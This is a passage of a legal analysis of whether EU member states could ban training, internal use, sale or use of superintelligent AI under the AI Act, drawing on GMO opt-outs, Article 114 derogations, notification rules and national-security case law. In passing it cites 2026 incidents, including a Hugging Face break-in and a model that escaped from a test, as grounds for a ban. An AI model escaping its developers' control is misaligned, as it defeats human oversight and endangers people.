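The government's main argument for clause A is that the Act does not govern training. Protocol 25, which has the same legal rank as the treaties, provides that when the EU acts in an area of shared competence, its action "only covers those elements governed by the Union act in question". If Article 2(8) excludes training from the Act, member states keep their power to regulate it, even though the Act harmonises the rules that apply to the same model later.

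Burelli cites an opinion that supports this argument. In January 2024 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, wrote in a case about Airbnb that a regulation does not rule out national laws outside its scope. Burelli thinks this principle does not help states that regulate AI in hospitals or courts, because the Act applies to every sector unless it expressly excludes one, as it does with defence. Article 2(8) is also an express exclusion, so Szpunar's principle should apply to training that the article covers.

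Article 4(3) TFEU also supports the argument that a member state can ban superintelligence. It lets the EU run research programmes, but not in a way that prevents member states from exercising their own competence over research. A government would present a ban on a dangerous line of research as an exercise of that competence. (Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union is a different rule, which requires states to cooperate sincerely with the EU.)

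This argument has a limit, because the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's internal-market power, not its power over research. In its 2000 judgment on tobacco advertising, the Court accepted that internal-market laws could affect health even though the treaty forbade the EU to harmonise national health laws. By analogy, Article 4(3) TFEU cannot protect a national research law from an internal-market act that actually harmonises the same matter. But the article does make it harder to infer that legislators took away the states' power over research when they excluded research from the Act.

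#### The purpose of the exclusion

A developer would reply that the exclusion exists to protect researchers. AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25* states that the Act should "respect freedom of science" and "should not undermine research and development activity". It would be strange if exempting laboratories from even the Act's moderate duties exposed them to prison sentences under national law. Article 2(8) also requires excluded research to comply with "applicable Union law" and does not mention national law.

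The 2026 amendments support the same conclusion. Under recital 12, the new prohibition on intimate images should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. Legislators again restricted what companies release and how people use it but left the underlying research free, a choice that a national ban on training would reverse.

This reply gives a plausible account of what legislators wanted, but it does not show that they forbade states to do otherwise. Recital 25 limits what "this Regulation" may do to research and does not mention national parliaments. Article 2(8) does not mention national law, but that cannot mean national law does not apply in laboratories, since planning, employment and criminal law all do. Exclusions normally leave a matter to whatever other law applies. The Act also excludes exclusively military AI, and by the developer's reasoning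 a state could not forbid its own arms companies to build such systems, which nobody would conclude.

The government therefore has the better argument on training that falls outside the Act. Its argument is weaker for commercial training, because Article 55 and the Commission's guidelines arguably extend a provider's duties back to the start of the large training run. A court could find that the Act governs the risks of development for those runs, and Protocol 25 would then count against the government.

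### The comparison with embryo research

A government defending clause A could point out that, for decades, some member states have criminalised research that others allow, even within the single market. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 threatens up to three years in prison for using a human embryo created outside the body for any purpose other than preserving it. Italy's Law 40 of 2004 also forbids experiments on embryos. Belgium permits embryo research under conditions, so a scientist in Liège can do work that would be a crime across the border in Aachen.

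The comparison shows that EU membership does not in itself prevent a state from banning a line of research on its territory. It is also evidence against the view that a ban is worthless if a neighbouring country permits the same work, since Germany did not need Belgium's agreement to decide what German laboratories may do.

But the EU has no act on embryo research comparable to the AI Act. Where EU law comes close to the subject, it expressly preserves national bans. The 2004 directive on human tissues and cells, which sets common quality and safety standards, does not affect national decisions to prohibit the use of particular types of cells. A German ban on using embryonic cells therefore has a clear basis in the text of EU law. The AI Act has no such provision for AI research, and recital 1 suggests the opposite.

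The reasons for the bans differ as well. Germany objects to destroying embryos, whatever the results of the research, and the EU has largely left that moral question to its members. A ban on superintelligence rests on the danger that people could lose control of it, which the Act already treats as a systemic risk and sets common duties to reduce. A court could accept that member states disagree about the moral status of an embryo and still want a single European assessment of how dangerous a model is.

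Finally, a company can sell a trained model throughout the EU almost as soon as training ends, whereas most embryo experiments produce knowledge but no product. The comparison therefore works best for a public or private laboratory that trains a model only to study it, and poorly for a company whose next commercial product depends on the training run.

### What the Commission objected to in Italy

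Italy is the only member state to have tested how the Commission responds to a general national AI law. Its government approved a bill in April 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act, and later sent it to the Commission under the notification procedure for technical rules. In early November 2024, the Commission replied with a detailed opinion, C(2024)7814, which identified conflicts with EU law.

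Accounts of the opinion differ. Burelli, working from the Italian parliamentary record, reports formal objections to only two provisions, one on labelling AI-generated content and one on public procurement. *AI Legislation*, a summary of the opinion by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives a longer list that includes definitions, health care, the professions, the courts and penalties. Both accounts could be right if the Commission formally objected to the two provisions that counted as technical rules and only commented on the others. Burelli notes that the definitions and sector-specific rules were not technical rules for this purpose.

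Agrati (2025) traces the bill's path through parliament in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*. The table combines that account with those of Burelli and Hogan Lovells.

| Original Italian proposal | Problem under EU law | Change by the Senate in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts and videos made with AI must carry a visible "IA" mark, and video platforms must let users flag such content | Duplicates and exceeds the Act's transparency rules | Deleted the whole article |
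| Public buyers favour AI suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italian data centres | Vague term, and preference for Italian sites | Referred to "strategic" data and made the preference optional |
| Italy's own definition of an AI model | Differs from the EU definition | Referred to the Act's definitions |
| Doctors must explain the benefits of AI and the logic of its decisions | Demands more information than the Act | Kept only the patient's right to know that AI is in use |
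| Professionals may use AI only for supporting tasks | Restricts systems that are not high-risk | Softened the wording |
| Judges may use AI only for organising work and legal research | Restricts more than the Act does | Reserved decisions to judges without listing permitted uses |

ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a law firm's review after the Senate vote, said the changes had resolved only the problem with definitions. Agrati gives the Senate more credit but thought in July 2025 that the Commission might still take Italy to court. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* reports that the Commission had also questioned the independence of the two government agencies Italy chose as its AI authorities, and that Italy appointed them anyway.

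The bill became Law 132/2025 and entered into force on 10 October 2025. Covington's *Italy Adopts Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) explains that Article 1(2) requires courts and officials to interpret the law in line with the AI Act. Article 3(5) also rules out any obligations beyond those in EU law, a limit that Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law* attributes to the Commission's scrutiny. The government has kept to this approach, giving preliminary approval on 10 June 2026 to decrees that implement the AI Act, according to Jones Day's *Italy’s AI Compliance Push Enters A New Phase* (2026).

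Italy's experience suggests that the Commission would oppose clauses C and D. If Hogan Lovells is right, the Commission asked Italy to remove limits on how lawyers and other professionals use ordinary AI systems, so it would hardly accept a ban on using or selling an entire class of AI. Clause D would also go much further than the labelling rules that the Commission formally objected to.

The Italian case provides almost no evidence on clause A. The version in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) lays down principles for research, experimentation and development as well as use. None of these accounts reports an objection to national rules on research as such. But Italy did not propose to prohibit any training, so the Commission had little reason to object.

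Given the dispute over definitions, a national ban should refer to the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model rather than write its own. Agrati adds that, under case law going back to *Variola* in 1973, states may not present directly applicable EU rules as national ones by copying them into a statute. A ban does need its own definition of superintelligence, because the Act has none, but that definition should describe only what the ban prohibits and not create a rival to the Act's class of systemic-risk models.

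### How each clause would probably fare

As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice is not known to have ruled on how far the AI Act pre-empts national law. The following are predictions of how it would rule if the state could not rely on a derogation or on national security.

Clause C would almost certainly fail. The Act's articles harmonise the release of general-purpose models, set the conditions for release and put the Commission in charge of enforcing them. The government's arguments about recitals and research do not apply to a model that is ready for sale.

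Clause D would probably fail too. The Act harmonises rules on the use of AI systems, and the powers it leaves to member states are far too narrow to allow a general ban. The Act places no duties on private users, but that would not make the clause lawful. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, the treaty rules on free movement also apply to limits on use that substantially impede a product's access to the market. Few consumers would pay for a model if using it were a crime.

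Whether the Act rules out clause B depends on how the company uses its model internally. If the company runs the model in everyday work, the better view is that it has put an AI system into service for its own use, and that the state may not ban what the Act permits. There is a stronger argument that the Act does not cover a model that researchers are still testing or built solely for scientific research. The clause would therefore be safer if it covered only those cases, but it would then exempt a company that uses its best model to build the next one, which is the case that most worries Pistillo.

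The more the AI Act covers before a model's release, the less it leaves for national law to cover, which puts supporters of strict AI rules in an awkward position. Pistillo's arguments for applying the Act to internal use, if accepted, would let the AI Office supervise the most dangerous models before release, but they would also weaken a member state's claim to ban that use. The Commission's efforts to hold developers responsible for incidents during testing involve the same trade-off.

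Clause A has the best chance of being compatible with the AI Act. A Member State can probably prohibit training on its territory when the developer does not intend to release or use the model, because Article 2(8) excludes that work from the Act and Protocol 25 leaves it to the Member States. When the developer plans a commercial release, it is unclear whether the state can prohibit the training.

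A drafter should therefore put the training ban, clause A, in a separate provision that makes sense without the others. National courts set aside only the parts of a statute that conflict with EU law, so clause A could stay in force even if they set aside clauses C and D. Clause A alone would stop companies from training superintelligence in that country, but not from selling access there to a model trained elsewhere.

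## Exceptions for new evidence and for national security

A member state might still be able to apply the example bill where the AI Act pre-empts it, if EU law makes an exception. The treaties contain a procedure for departing from common rules, and they leave national security to the states.

### The derogation procedure in Article 114

Most of the AI Act is based on Article 114 TFEU, the internal-market article. This article lets a state ask the Commission for a derogation, which is permission to keep or adopt a national rule that departs from harmonised EU rules. What the state has to prove depends on whether its rule is older than the EU's.

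Paragraph 4 sets a fairly generous test for an older rule. A state may justify the rule by the need to protect the environment or the working environment, or by the "major needs" in Article 36 TFEU (European Union, 2020). Those needs include public security and the protection of human life and health.

Paragraph 5 covers new rules and sets four conditions:

- New scientific evidence supports the rule.
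- The evidence relates to protecting the environment or the working environment.
- The rule responds to a problem specific to that state.
- The problem arose after the EU adopted the harmonised rules.

Paragraph 5 does not cover public security or human health outside the workplace. In *Land Oberoesterreich v Commission* (2005), the Court of First Instance (now the EU's General Court) explained why the test for new national laws is harder to meet than the test for existing ones. When EU legislators harmonise a subject, they can take existing national laws into account. They cannot do that with a law that comes later, so a new law is more likely to undermine the common rules.

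No member state seems to have had a ban on superintelligence when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so a government would have to use paragraph 5. Paragraph 4 could matter later, because the Act probably leaves non-commercial training to the states for now. If a state banned training now and the EU later extended the Act to all training, the ban would predate the EU rule, and the state could apply to keep it on grounds of public security. A government that wants clause A therefore has a reason to pass it early.

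The state must first send the Commission the rule and its reasons. Even if the state meets the conditions, the Commission must check that the rule is not arbitrary discrimination, a disguised restriction on trade or an obstacle to the internal market. The Commission has six months to approve or reject the rule, and the rule counts as approved if the Commission does not decide in time. It can extend the deadline by up to six months if the matter is complex and there is no danger to human health. A government that describes superintelligence as a threat to human life could argue that the Commission may not extend the deadline. This would help the government only slightly, because the Commission can reject the rule as soon as it finds one condition that the state has not met.

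The state may not apply the rule while it waits. If the Commission approves the rule, paragraph 7 requires it to examine immediately whether to propose a change to the EU rules. Under paragraph 9, the Commission or another state may go directly to the Court of Justice if it believes that a government is misusing the procedure.

### Upper Austria's ban on genetically modified crops

The 2005 judgment concerned Upper Austria, a province with many small farms and a large organic sector. In March 2003, Austria notified the Commission of a provincial bill that would have banned farmers from planting genetically modified seed for three years. It would also have banned breeding and releasing genetically modified animals for hunting and fishing. EU Directive 2001/18 already required a risk assessment and official consent before anyone could release or sell a genetically modified organism.

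Austria supported its request with a report on farming areas free of genetic modification. The Commission sent the report to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, which found no new evidence in it and no sign that Upper Austria had unusual ecosystems. On 2 September 2003, just within the six-month limit, the Commission refused the request. It agreed with EFSA about the evidence and found no problem specific to Upper Austria, since every member state has small farms. Austria had also invoked the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before the science is settled, but the Commission considered that argument too general.

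Austria and the province sued and lost. The Court of First Instance examined only whether the problem was specific to Upper Austria, because a state has to prove that it meets every condition. At the hearing, the province could not say whether anyone had ever found genetically modified organisms on its territory. It had acted because a temporary agreement among member states to approve no new modified organisms was about to end. The precautionary principle made no difference, because the Commission had to refuse once one condition failed.

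Austria also complained that it had no chance to answer EFSA's opinion before the Commission relied on it, but the judges held that the Commission did not have to offer one. A government should therefore put its whole case, including replies to likely objections, into its first notification.

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 13 September 2007 (UN Environment Programme, 2007), four and a half years after the notification. But it relaxed the test slightly by accepting that a problem can be specific to a state without being unique to it, as long as it is unusual.

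### Applying the conditions to superintelligence

A government could probably show that it has new evidence, since the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents involving models from Anthropic and Google came to light in 2026, two years after the EU adopted the AI Act. The Commission could ask its scientific panel on AI to assess this evidence, much as it asked EFSA about the Austrian report. The panel might object that the incidents involved existing models and that conclusions about superintelligence are extrapolation, but the government would at least have incidents to point to, which Austria did not.

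The evidence would also have to concern the environment or the working environment, and the request would probably fail this requirement. "Working environment" has a broad meaning in EU law. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, describes a judgment that extended it to any working conditions that affect health and safety. A government could point out that laboratory staff would be the first people near a dangerous model. That would justify safety rules for laboratories, but hardly a ban meant to protect the whole population.

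The natural environment is not a much better ground. Large training runs use a great deal of electricity and water, but a state could reduce this use by limiting all data centres, whatever they compute. Ireland might prove a problem specific to itself, because data centres use an unusually large share of its electricity, more than a fifth. But it already had that problem before June 2024, so it would fail the condition on timing.

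The hardest requirement for a superintelligence ban to meet is that the problem be specific to the member state adopting it. Supporters of a ban fear that people everywhere could lose control of AI, and a danger that threatens all 27 member states equally is not specific to any of them. A state with the EU's largest training site might call its position unusual because an accident could start there, but neighbouring states would face the same consequences.

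It is less clear whether the problem arose after the Act. Recital 110 already lists problems of control among the systemic risks of general-purpose models, so the Commission could say that the incidents only confirmed a known risk. The government could reply that legislators had imagined such models but nobody had yet built one. Even if the government won this argument, the request would fail the requirement that the problem be specific to that Member State, and very likely the environmental requirement too.

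Paragraph 8 offers a smaller remedy. If a state raises a specific public health problem in a harmonised field, the Commission must immediately examine whether to propose measures. This does not permit the state to act itself, and the state would again have difficulty showing that the problem is "specific".

### How states gained the right to ban the crops

Upper Austria eventually got its ban through a change in EU law. By 2015, several states had used emergency measures or Article 114(5) to try to keep genetically modified crops out, and decisions on new crops had become very difficult. That year, *Directive (EU) 2015/412* gave states two other ways to prohibit cultivation.

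A state can ask to have its territory excluded from the EU authorisation of a crop. It does not have to give reasons, and the exclusion takes effect unless the company that applied for the authorisation objects within 30 days. If the company objects, or the state did not ask in time, the state can pass its own ban on compelling grounds such as land use, agricultural policy or socio-economic effects. It can cite public policy only together with another ground. The state must send the Commission a draft of the ban and wait 75 days before adopting it, but the Commission's comments are not binding.

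For crops already authorised, states had until 3 October 2015 to ask for an exclusion. Nineteen did so for MON 810, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016) shows that 17 of them, including Austria, excluded their whole territory. Belgium excluded only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom excluded Northern Ireland, Scotland and Wales. Not counting the United Kingdom, 18 of today's 27 member states excluded all or part of their territory. Monsanto did not object to any of the requests.

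The company had little to lose. According to a US Department of Agriculture report cited in World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*, the opt-outs would not affect cultivation, because the countries where farmers grew the maize had not opted out.

An Italian farmer, Giorgio Fidenato, has tested both the old and the new kind of ban. Italy first prohibited MON 810 maize through an emergency measure. In 2017, in a case against Fidenato, the Court of Justice held that states may not take emergency measures unless the crop is evidently likely to pose a serious risk, as EUbusiness reported. By then Italy had also banned the maize under the opt-out, with effect from March 2016. Fidenato planted it despite the new ban, and the authorities fined him and ordered him to destroy the crop.

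This time Fidenato lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026), a press release on the judgment of 5 February, explains that EU legislators have broad discretion in a field that raises complex scientific, political and economic questions. The opt-out did not discriminate between farmers in different member states, and it did not violate the free movement of goods, since companies could still import products containing the maize and consumers could still buy them. Because Monsanto had not objected, Italy did not have to justify the ban. FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C-364/24 and C-393/24 / Judgment* (2026), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, adds that states may punish people who break such a ban.

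### What an opt-out in the AI Act would have to say

*GMOs in the Internal Market*, an article on the directive, describes it as an attempt at "de-harmonisation", in which the EU takes apart some of its own common rules. Legislators could do the same with the AI Act. Recital 1 allows national restrictions that the Act explicitly authorises, so an opt-out would fit the Act's existing structure. It might read as follows:

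> A member state may prohibit, on all or part of its territory, the training and internal use of general-purpose AI models above the threshold in Annex X. It may do so because of risks that this Regulation also addresses. The prohibition must be proportionate and must not discriminate between providers from different member states. It shall not affect the free movement of models that comply with this Regulation.

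The second sentence departs from the crop directive. Under that directive, a state that bans a crop may not contradict EFSA's assessment of the crop's risks to health and the environment, and has to rely on other grounds. The same restriction would defeat a ban on superintelligence, because loss of control is both the reason for the ban and a systemic risk under the Act. Without the second sentence, a state would have to rely on grounds such as energy use or a lack of public consent.

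Research would also need different treatment. The directive states that crop bans should not prevent biotechnology research that follows the necessary safety rules, and Germany excluded research from its request. A ban on superintelligence targets research, so the opt-out has to mention training explicitly. An opt-out that did so would remove most of the doubt about whether states may prohibit commercial training under clause A, and would also cover clause B.

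The last sentence follows the directive closely. Italy can stop a farmer from planting MON 810 but cannot stop a shop from selling products that contain it. An AI opt-out with the same limit would leave clauses C and D unlawful. Legislators could also let states prohibit sales, but the Court accepted the crop bans partly because they did not restrict trade.

Companies' consent would be harder to obtain than it was for maize. The AI Act does not provide for authorisation of general-purpose models, so the Commission would have no authorisation from which to exclude a state's territory. A developer with an expensive data centre in the country would also have good reason to object. The state would have to defend its ban on the merits and could not rely on the company's silence, as Italy did.

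Finally, pollen usually lands close to the plant, so measures in border areas can limit its spread. The directive requires states that grow genetically modified crops to take such measures to avoid contaminating neighbours that prohibit them. No comparable border measure exists for a model that escapes its developer's control, so an opt-out could keep laboratories out of a country without protecting it from an accident in a neighbouring one.

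### Action against one system or model

The AI Act has no opt-out, but it contains safeguard procedures for AI that turns out to be dangerous. *Article 79* requires market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, to evaluate whether an AI system complies with the Act if they have good reason to think it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

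A company that ignores the order faces a provisional ban on its system in the national market. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, and the ban counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, or within 30 days for practices that Article 5 prohibits. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the ban can stand.

According to a recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces, the procedure should apply to high-risk systems, systems that violate Article 5, and systems that violate the transparency rules and present a risk. A very capable general-purpose system might belong to none of these groups.

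Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The national authority can require the company to remove the danger, and the Commission then reviews the decision. This is the closest a national authority comes to restricting AI that meets all the EU's requirements. The page *Article 82* reports that legislators have not changed the provision since adopting it.

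For general-purpose models, the Commission holds this power. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before requesting risk reduction, it must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern at Union level. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. If the provider refuses a request, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

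A government can try to start this process through its national market surveillance authority, which can ask the Commission to act against a provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Companies that build on a model can also complain about its provider, and the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk. Asking the Commission to act is a realistic option for a state worried about a particular model, but the Commission decides what to do.

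All these powers apply to a specific system or model, usually one already on the market, so a regulator could not use them to stop all training above 10^27 operations. The Commission might be able to make a developer pause work on one model to reduce risk, if the Act already applied to that model, but it could not prevent another company from starting a similar training run.

### National security

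Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act likewise provides that the Act does not affect the states' competences concerning national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the task. It also excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes from the Act.

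The exclusion for military and security systems does not help with the example bill, which is about civilian laboratories. Under recital 24, even a military system falls under the Act if someone also uses it for civilian purposes. The government would have to rely on the more general wording about competences and argue that deciding whether superintelligence threatens the country, and prohibiting it if so, is a national security task.

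Article 346 TFEU (European Union, 2016) is narrower. It lets a state take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in connection with arms, munitions and war material, which the Council listed in 1958. These measures may not distort competition in products that are not specifically military. In *InsTiimi*, a 2012 case about a turntable that the Finnish army bought for electronic-warfare measurements, the Court held that if a product has largely similar civilian uses, an intended military use is not enough and the product's design must be specifically military. A general-purpose model is, by definition, not designed specifically for military use.

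Another part of Article 346 lets a state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A state could use this to keep an intelligence report about a laboratory secret, but not as a legal basis for closing the laboratory.

#### What the Court decided in 2020

The Court of Justice considered how far national security displaces EU law in two judgments on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data on who contacted whom, when and from where. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data about practically all their users.

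Several governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply to these laws because they protected national security. The Court accepted that states define their own essential security interests and choose how to protect them, but held that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a national measure from EU law. EU privacy law applied because the national laws imposed duties on private companies whose handling of data was already regulated by EU law. If the agencies had intercepted the data themselves without requiring anything of the companies, the EU's directive on privacy in communications would not have applied.

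*La Quadrature du Net* is more helpful to governments on what national security can justify. The Court described national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against activities that directly threaten the population, and ranked it above fighting even serious crime. A state facing a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" could order companies to store everyone's data, which EU law would otherwise forbid. The order had to be limited to what was strictly necessary and open to review by a court or independent body. It also had to be for a fixed period, which the state could renew if the threat continued. In *Privacy International*, by contrast, the Court found the indiscriminate transfer of data to security and intelligence agencies unlawful.

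All four clauses of the example bill impose duties on private companies or their customers, so the word "security" in its title would not be enough to take the bill outside EU law. However, the AI Act has no equivalent of an important article that the Court relied on in the privacy directive. That article allowed states to restrict the directive's rights for national security, and the Court reasoned that it would be pointless if such restrictions were outside the directive altogether.

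A government could use that difference to argue that Article 2(3) must protect more than the exclusion in the privacy directive did. But the difference is also a risk for the government, because if the Court reads Article 2(3) narrowly, the Act has no second provision that could justify the ban.

#### The best case for a ban

The government would build its case mainly on the 2026 incidents. If hackers working for a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face, any government would treat it as a matter for its security services. An attack on a hospital or power company is no less dangerous when it comes from a model that escaped from a test, and the Court's description of national security does not require a human enemy. If developers cannot contain their current models, a government can plausibly argue that the danger from far more capable ones is foreseeable.

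Member states already restrict commercial technology for security reasons. In October 2020, Sweden's telecoms regulator barred operators from using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in new 5G networks, after assessments by the security service and the armed forces. Swedish courts upheld the decision. The EU's telecoms code, like the AI Act, preserves member states' powers over public security. The Swedish ban applied to ordinary companies, so national security measures can cover commercial activity.

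To use this precedent, a government would need an assessment by its own security service, not just a parliamentary debate that cites newspaper reports. The ban should apply only to training and internal use above a high threshold and expire after a year or two unless the government shows that the threat continues. Companies should be able to challenge it before an independent court. A ban with these limits would come close to meeting the conditions in *La Quadrature du Net*, but it would be much weaker than the permanent prohibition some campaigners want.

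#### The objection that it regulates ordinary business

A developer would point out that Sweden excluded a particular supplier because of its links to a foreign state, whereas the example bill would apply to every company, including one with an excellent safety record and no foreign connections. The bill would regulate how companies make a commercial product, which is a normal subject for internal-market law. If a state could take any product out of harmonisation by calling it a security threat, the AI Act would guarantee very little. The Court rejected a general exception for public safety as early as 1986, in *Johnston*, a case about women in the Northern Irish police.

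The wording of Article 2(3) supports this objection. A state "entrusts" a task to someone who works on its behalf, such as a contractor that analyses satellite images for the army. A company that trains a chatbot is not working for the state. The provision is most naturally read as protecting the state's own security work from the Act, and reading it as a power to prohibit other people's work would extend it considerably.

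The incidents are also weaker evidence than the government needs. They involved American companies, so a training ban in one member state would probably not have prevented them. The Commission has responded under the AI Act, and a court could ask why common EU supervision is not sufficient. The government could answer that the Commission acted only after the break-ins and that its power over unreleased models is disputed. This is a good answer for clauses A and B but does not help with clause C, because the Commission clearly can restrict a model once a company releases it.

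The exemption for military and national-security projects would also make the ban harder to defend in court. If superintelligence threatens the population because nobody can control it, a defence ministry's version is as dangerous as a company's, so a judge might conclude that the state objects only to private ownership. The bill would be more consistent if it also prohibited the state's own projects, which national law can do without help from the EU.

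The state would have to prove that a ban is necessary for its security. In 2018, the Court ruled against Austria for giving a single company the contract to print passports without inviting other bids. Austria had cited security, but it could not show that a tender with confidentiality requirements would have failed to protect its interests. A government banning superintelligence would likewise have to show why inspections, secure facilities or a licence would not be enough. It could argue that no such measure has yet been shown to contain a system more capable than its supervisors, but it would need technical evidence from independent experts.

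National security is therefore a more promising basis for a ban than Article 114(5), though the state would still be more likely to lose than to win. The argument is too weak to support clauses C and D. It has a reasonable chance only for a temporary ban on the largest commercial training runs and on internal use of the resulting models, supported by a specific threat assessment. For training that will never lead to a release or internal use, the state should rely first on the research exclusion in Article 2(8), which does not require it to prove a threat.

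## Notifying a national ban and defending it in court

Even if the training ban in clause A falls outside the AI Act, at least for models that the developer does not plan to release, other EU rules would still apply to it. The government would probably have to send the bill to the Commission before parliament adopts it. The ban would also have to comply with the treaty rules on free movement and with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects research and business.

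### Which bills a government must notify

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015) requires member states to send the Commission any draft "technical regulation" before they adopt it. Besides technical standards for products, the term covers rules aimed specifically at information society services, which companies normally provide for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the user's request. It also covers laws that prohibit making, importing, selling or using a product, or providing or using such a service. In 1997, for instance, the Court of Justice held that Italy should have notified its ban on asbestos.

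Clauses C and D plainly need notification because they prohibit supplying or using cloud access to a model, which is an information society service. Clause A is harder to classify. A company that trains a model for itself is not serving a customer, and it is unclear whether a trained model counts as an "industrially manufactured product". A data centre that rents out computers for training does provide a service, but a rule that affects such services only incidentally is not a technical regulation.

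A government could therefore argue that it need not notify clause A, but relying on that argument would be unwise. Notification would usually delay the ban by a few months, whereas a wrongful failure to notify would make it unenforceable. The Court of Justice established this rule in *CIA Security* in 1996. A Belgian seller of burglar alarms had sued two competitors for claiming that its alarm lacked the approval that Belgian law required. Belgium had never notified the approval rules, and the Court held that national courts must refuse to apply them. In *Schwibbert* in 2007, the Court applied the same principle to a man prosecuted in Italy over CDs that lacked a compulsory mark. A developer charged under an unnotified clause A could escape conviction without disputing the facts.

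The same penalty applies to a state that notifies a bill but adopts it before the waiting period ends. In *Unilever* in 2000, a buyer refused to pay for olive oil because the labels did not comply with a new Italian law. Italy had notified that law but adopted it during the waiting period, so the Court held that the national judge must disregard the law.

### How long the state has to wait

The waiting period, or standstill, lasts three months from the day the Commission receives the draft. The other member states can also examine the draft and object, according to the European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief*.

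The European Commission's *TRIS Leaflet* describes three possible reactions to a notified bill. Comments do not extend the standstill, although the state should take them into account. A detailed opinion, which sets out a conflict with EU law, extends the standstill by three months, or by one month for rules on information society services. The state must explain how it will respond to the opinion, but it may adopt the bill once the standstill ends. The Commission can also postpone adoption if EU legislation on the same subject is forthcoming.

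A postponement lasts twelve months from notification and can grow to eighteen if the Council reaches its first-reading position on the EU proposal in that time. To postpone national rules on products, the Commission need only announce that it intends to propose EU legislation, but for rules on services it must already have presented a proposal. As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have proposed any EU law against superintelligence. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) mentions a Cloud and AI Development Act, but that act is meant to expand computing capacity in the EU and would be a strained reason to postpone a limit on training.

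The table assumes that the Commission receives the example bill on 1 March 2027.

| What happens | Earliest date for adoption |
|---|---|
| No reaction, or only comments | 2 June 2027 |
| Detailed opinion, if the bill contains rules on services | 2 July 2027 |
| Detailed opinion, if the bill contains rules on products | 2 September 2027 |
| Postponement because of planned or proposed EU legislation | Early March 2028 |
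| Postponement, and the Council reaches its first-reading position | Early September 2028 |

These dates hold only if the bill stays much the same, because a state must notify again if it significantly widens the bill's scope or makes it stricter. If parliament lowered the training threshold from 10^27 to 10^26 operations in June, the three months would probably start again. The government should therefore settle the threshold before notifying. It should also put clause A in a separate bill, so that objections to clauses C and D do not delay it.

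In an emergency, a state can skip the standstill. According to EU Monitor, the circumstances must be serious and unforeseeable. The directive also requires a threat to an interest such as public health or safety, and too little time for consultation. A government might have met these conditions in the days after the Hugging Face break-in. By December 2026, it could hardly call another such incident unforeseeable unless it were much worse. The state must still send the Commission the text and its reasons, and the Commission can act against a state that misuses the procedure.

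### The treaty rules on free movement

A national training ban would restrict three of the EU treaty freedoms. An American company's Irish subsidiary could not open a training site in the banning state (freedom of establishment), a French developer could not rent a data centre there for a large training run (services), and a German fund could not invest in a laboratory there that planned such a run (capital). A domestic company with only domestic investors could not normally invoke these freedoms, but few large AI projects are purely domestic.

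The Court of Justice accepts such restrictions if they apply without discrimination, serve a legitimate aim, are suitable for achieving it and go no further than necessary. The state must also pursue the aim consistently. Protecting the public from a dangerous technology is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about the other conditions.

#### What a state may decide for itself

*Omega*, decided in 2004, is the government's most useful precedent. The company Omega ran a laserdrome in Bonn where players shot at each other with laser guns, using equipment and a game format from a British company. The city prohibited games that involved "playing at killing" people, because they offended human dignity, which the German constitution protects. The game was lawful in Britain, so the ban restricted the British company's freedom to provide services.

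The Court upheld the ban. A state may rely on public policy only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, but other member states need not share its view of how to protect that interest. The Court also noted that Bonn's ban covered only the version of the game with human targets.

A government defending clause A could therefore argue that it does not matter whether other member states prefer to regulate large training runs or leave them alone. It could also argue that the clause allows most AI research, just as Bonn still allowed other laser games. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because a ban on superintelligence depends on a forecast about a technology that does not yet exist, whereas Bonn only had to decide whether to accept a game in which players were already shooting at each other.

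#### Uncertain risks

Upper Austria could not rely on the precautionary principle because it had not met a condition for derogating from harmonised rules. A ban outside the harmonised field does not have to meet that condition, so a member state can rely more on the principle to defend it.

In a 2003 judgment on Danish food law, the Court explained how much evidence a state needs. Denmark had allowed foods with added vitamins or minerals only if the Danish population needed those nutrients. The Court accepted that a state may choose its own level of protection while the science is uncertain, and may act if the risk would be likely to cause real harm should it materialise. But the state must first assess the risk thoroughly, and the risk cannot be purely hypothetical. Denmark lost because it had applied a general rule without examining the danger of each added substance.

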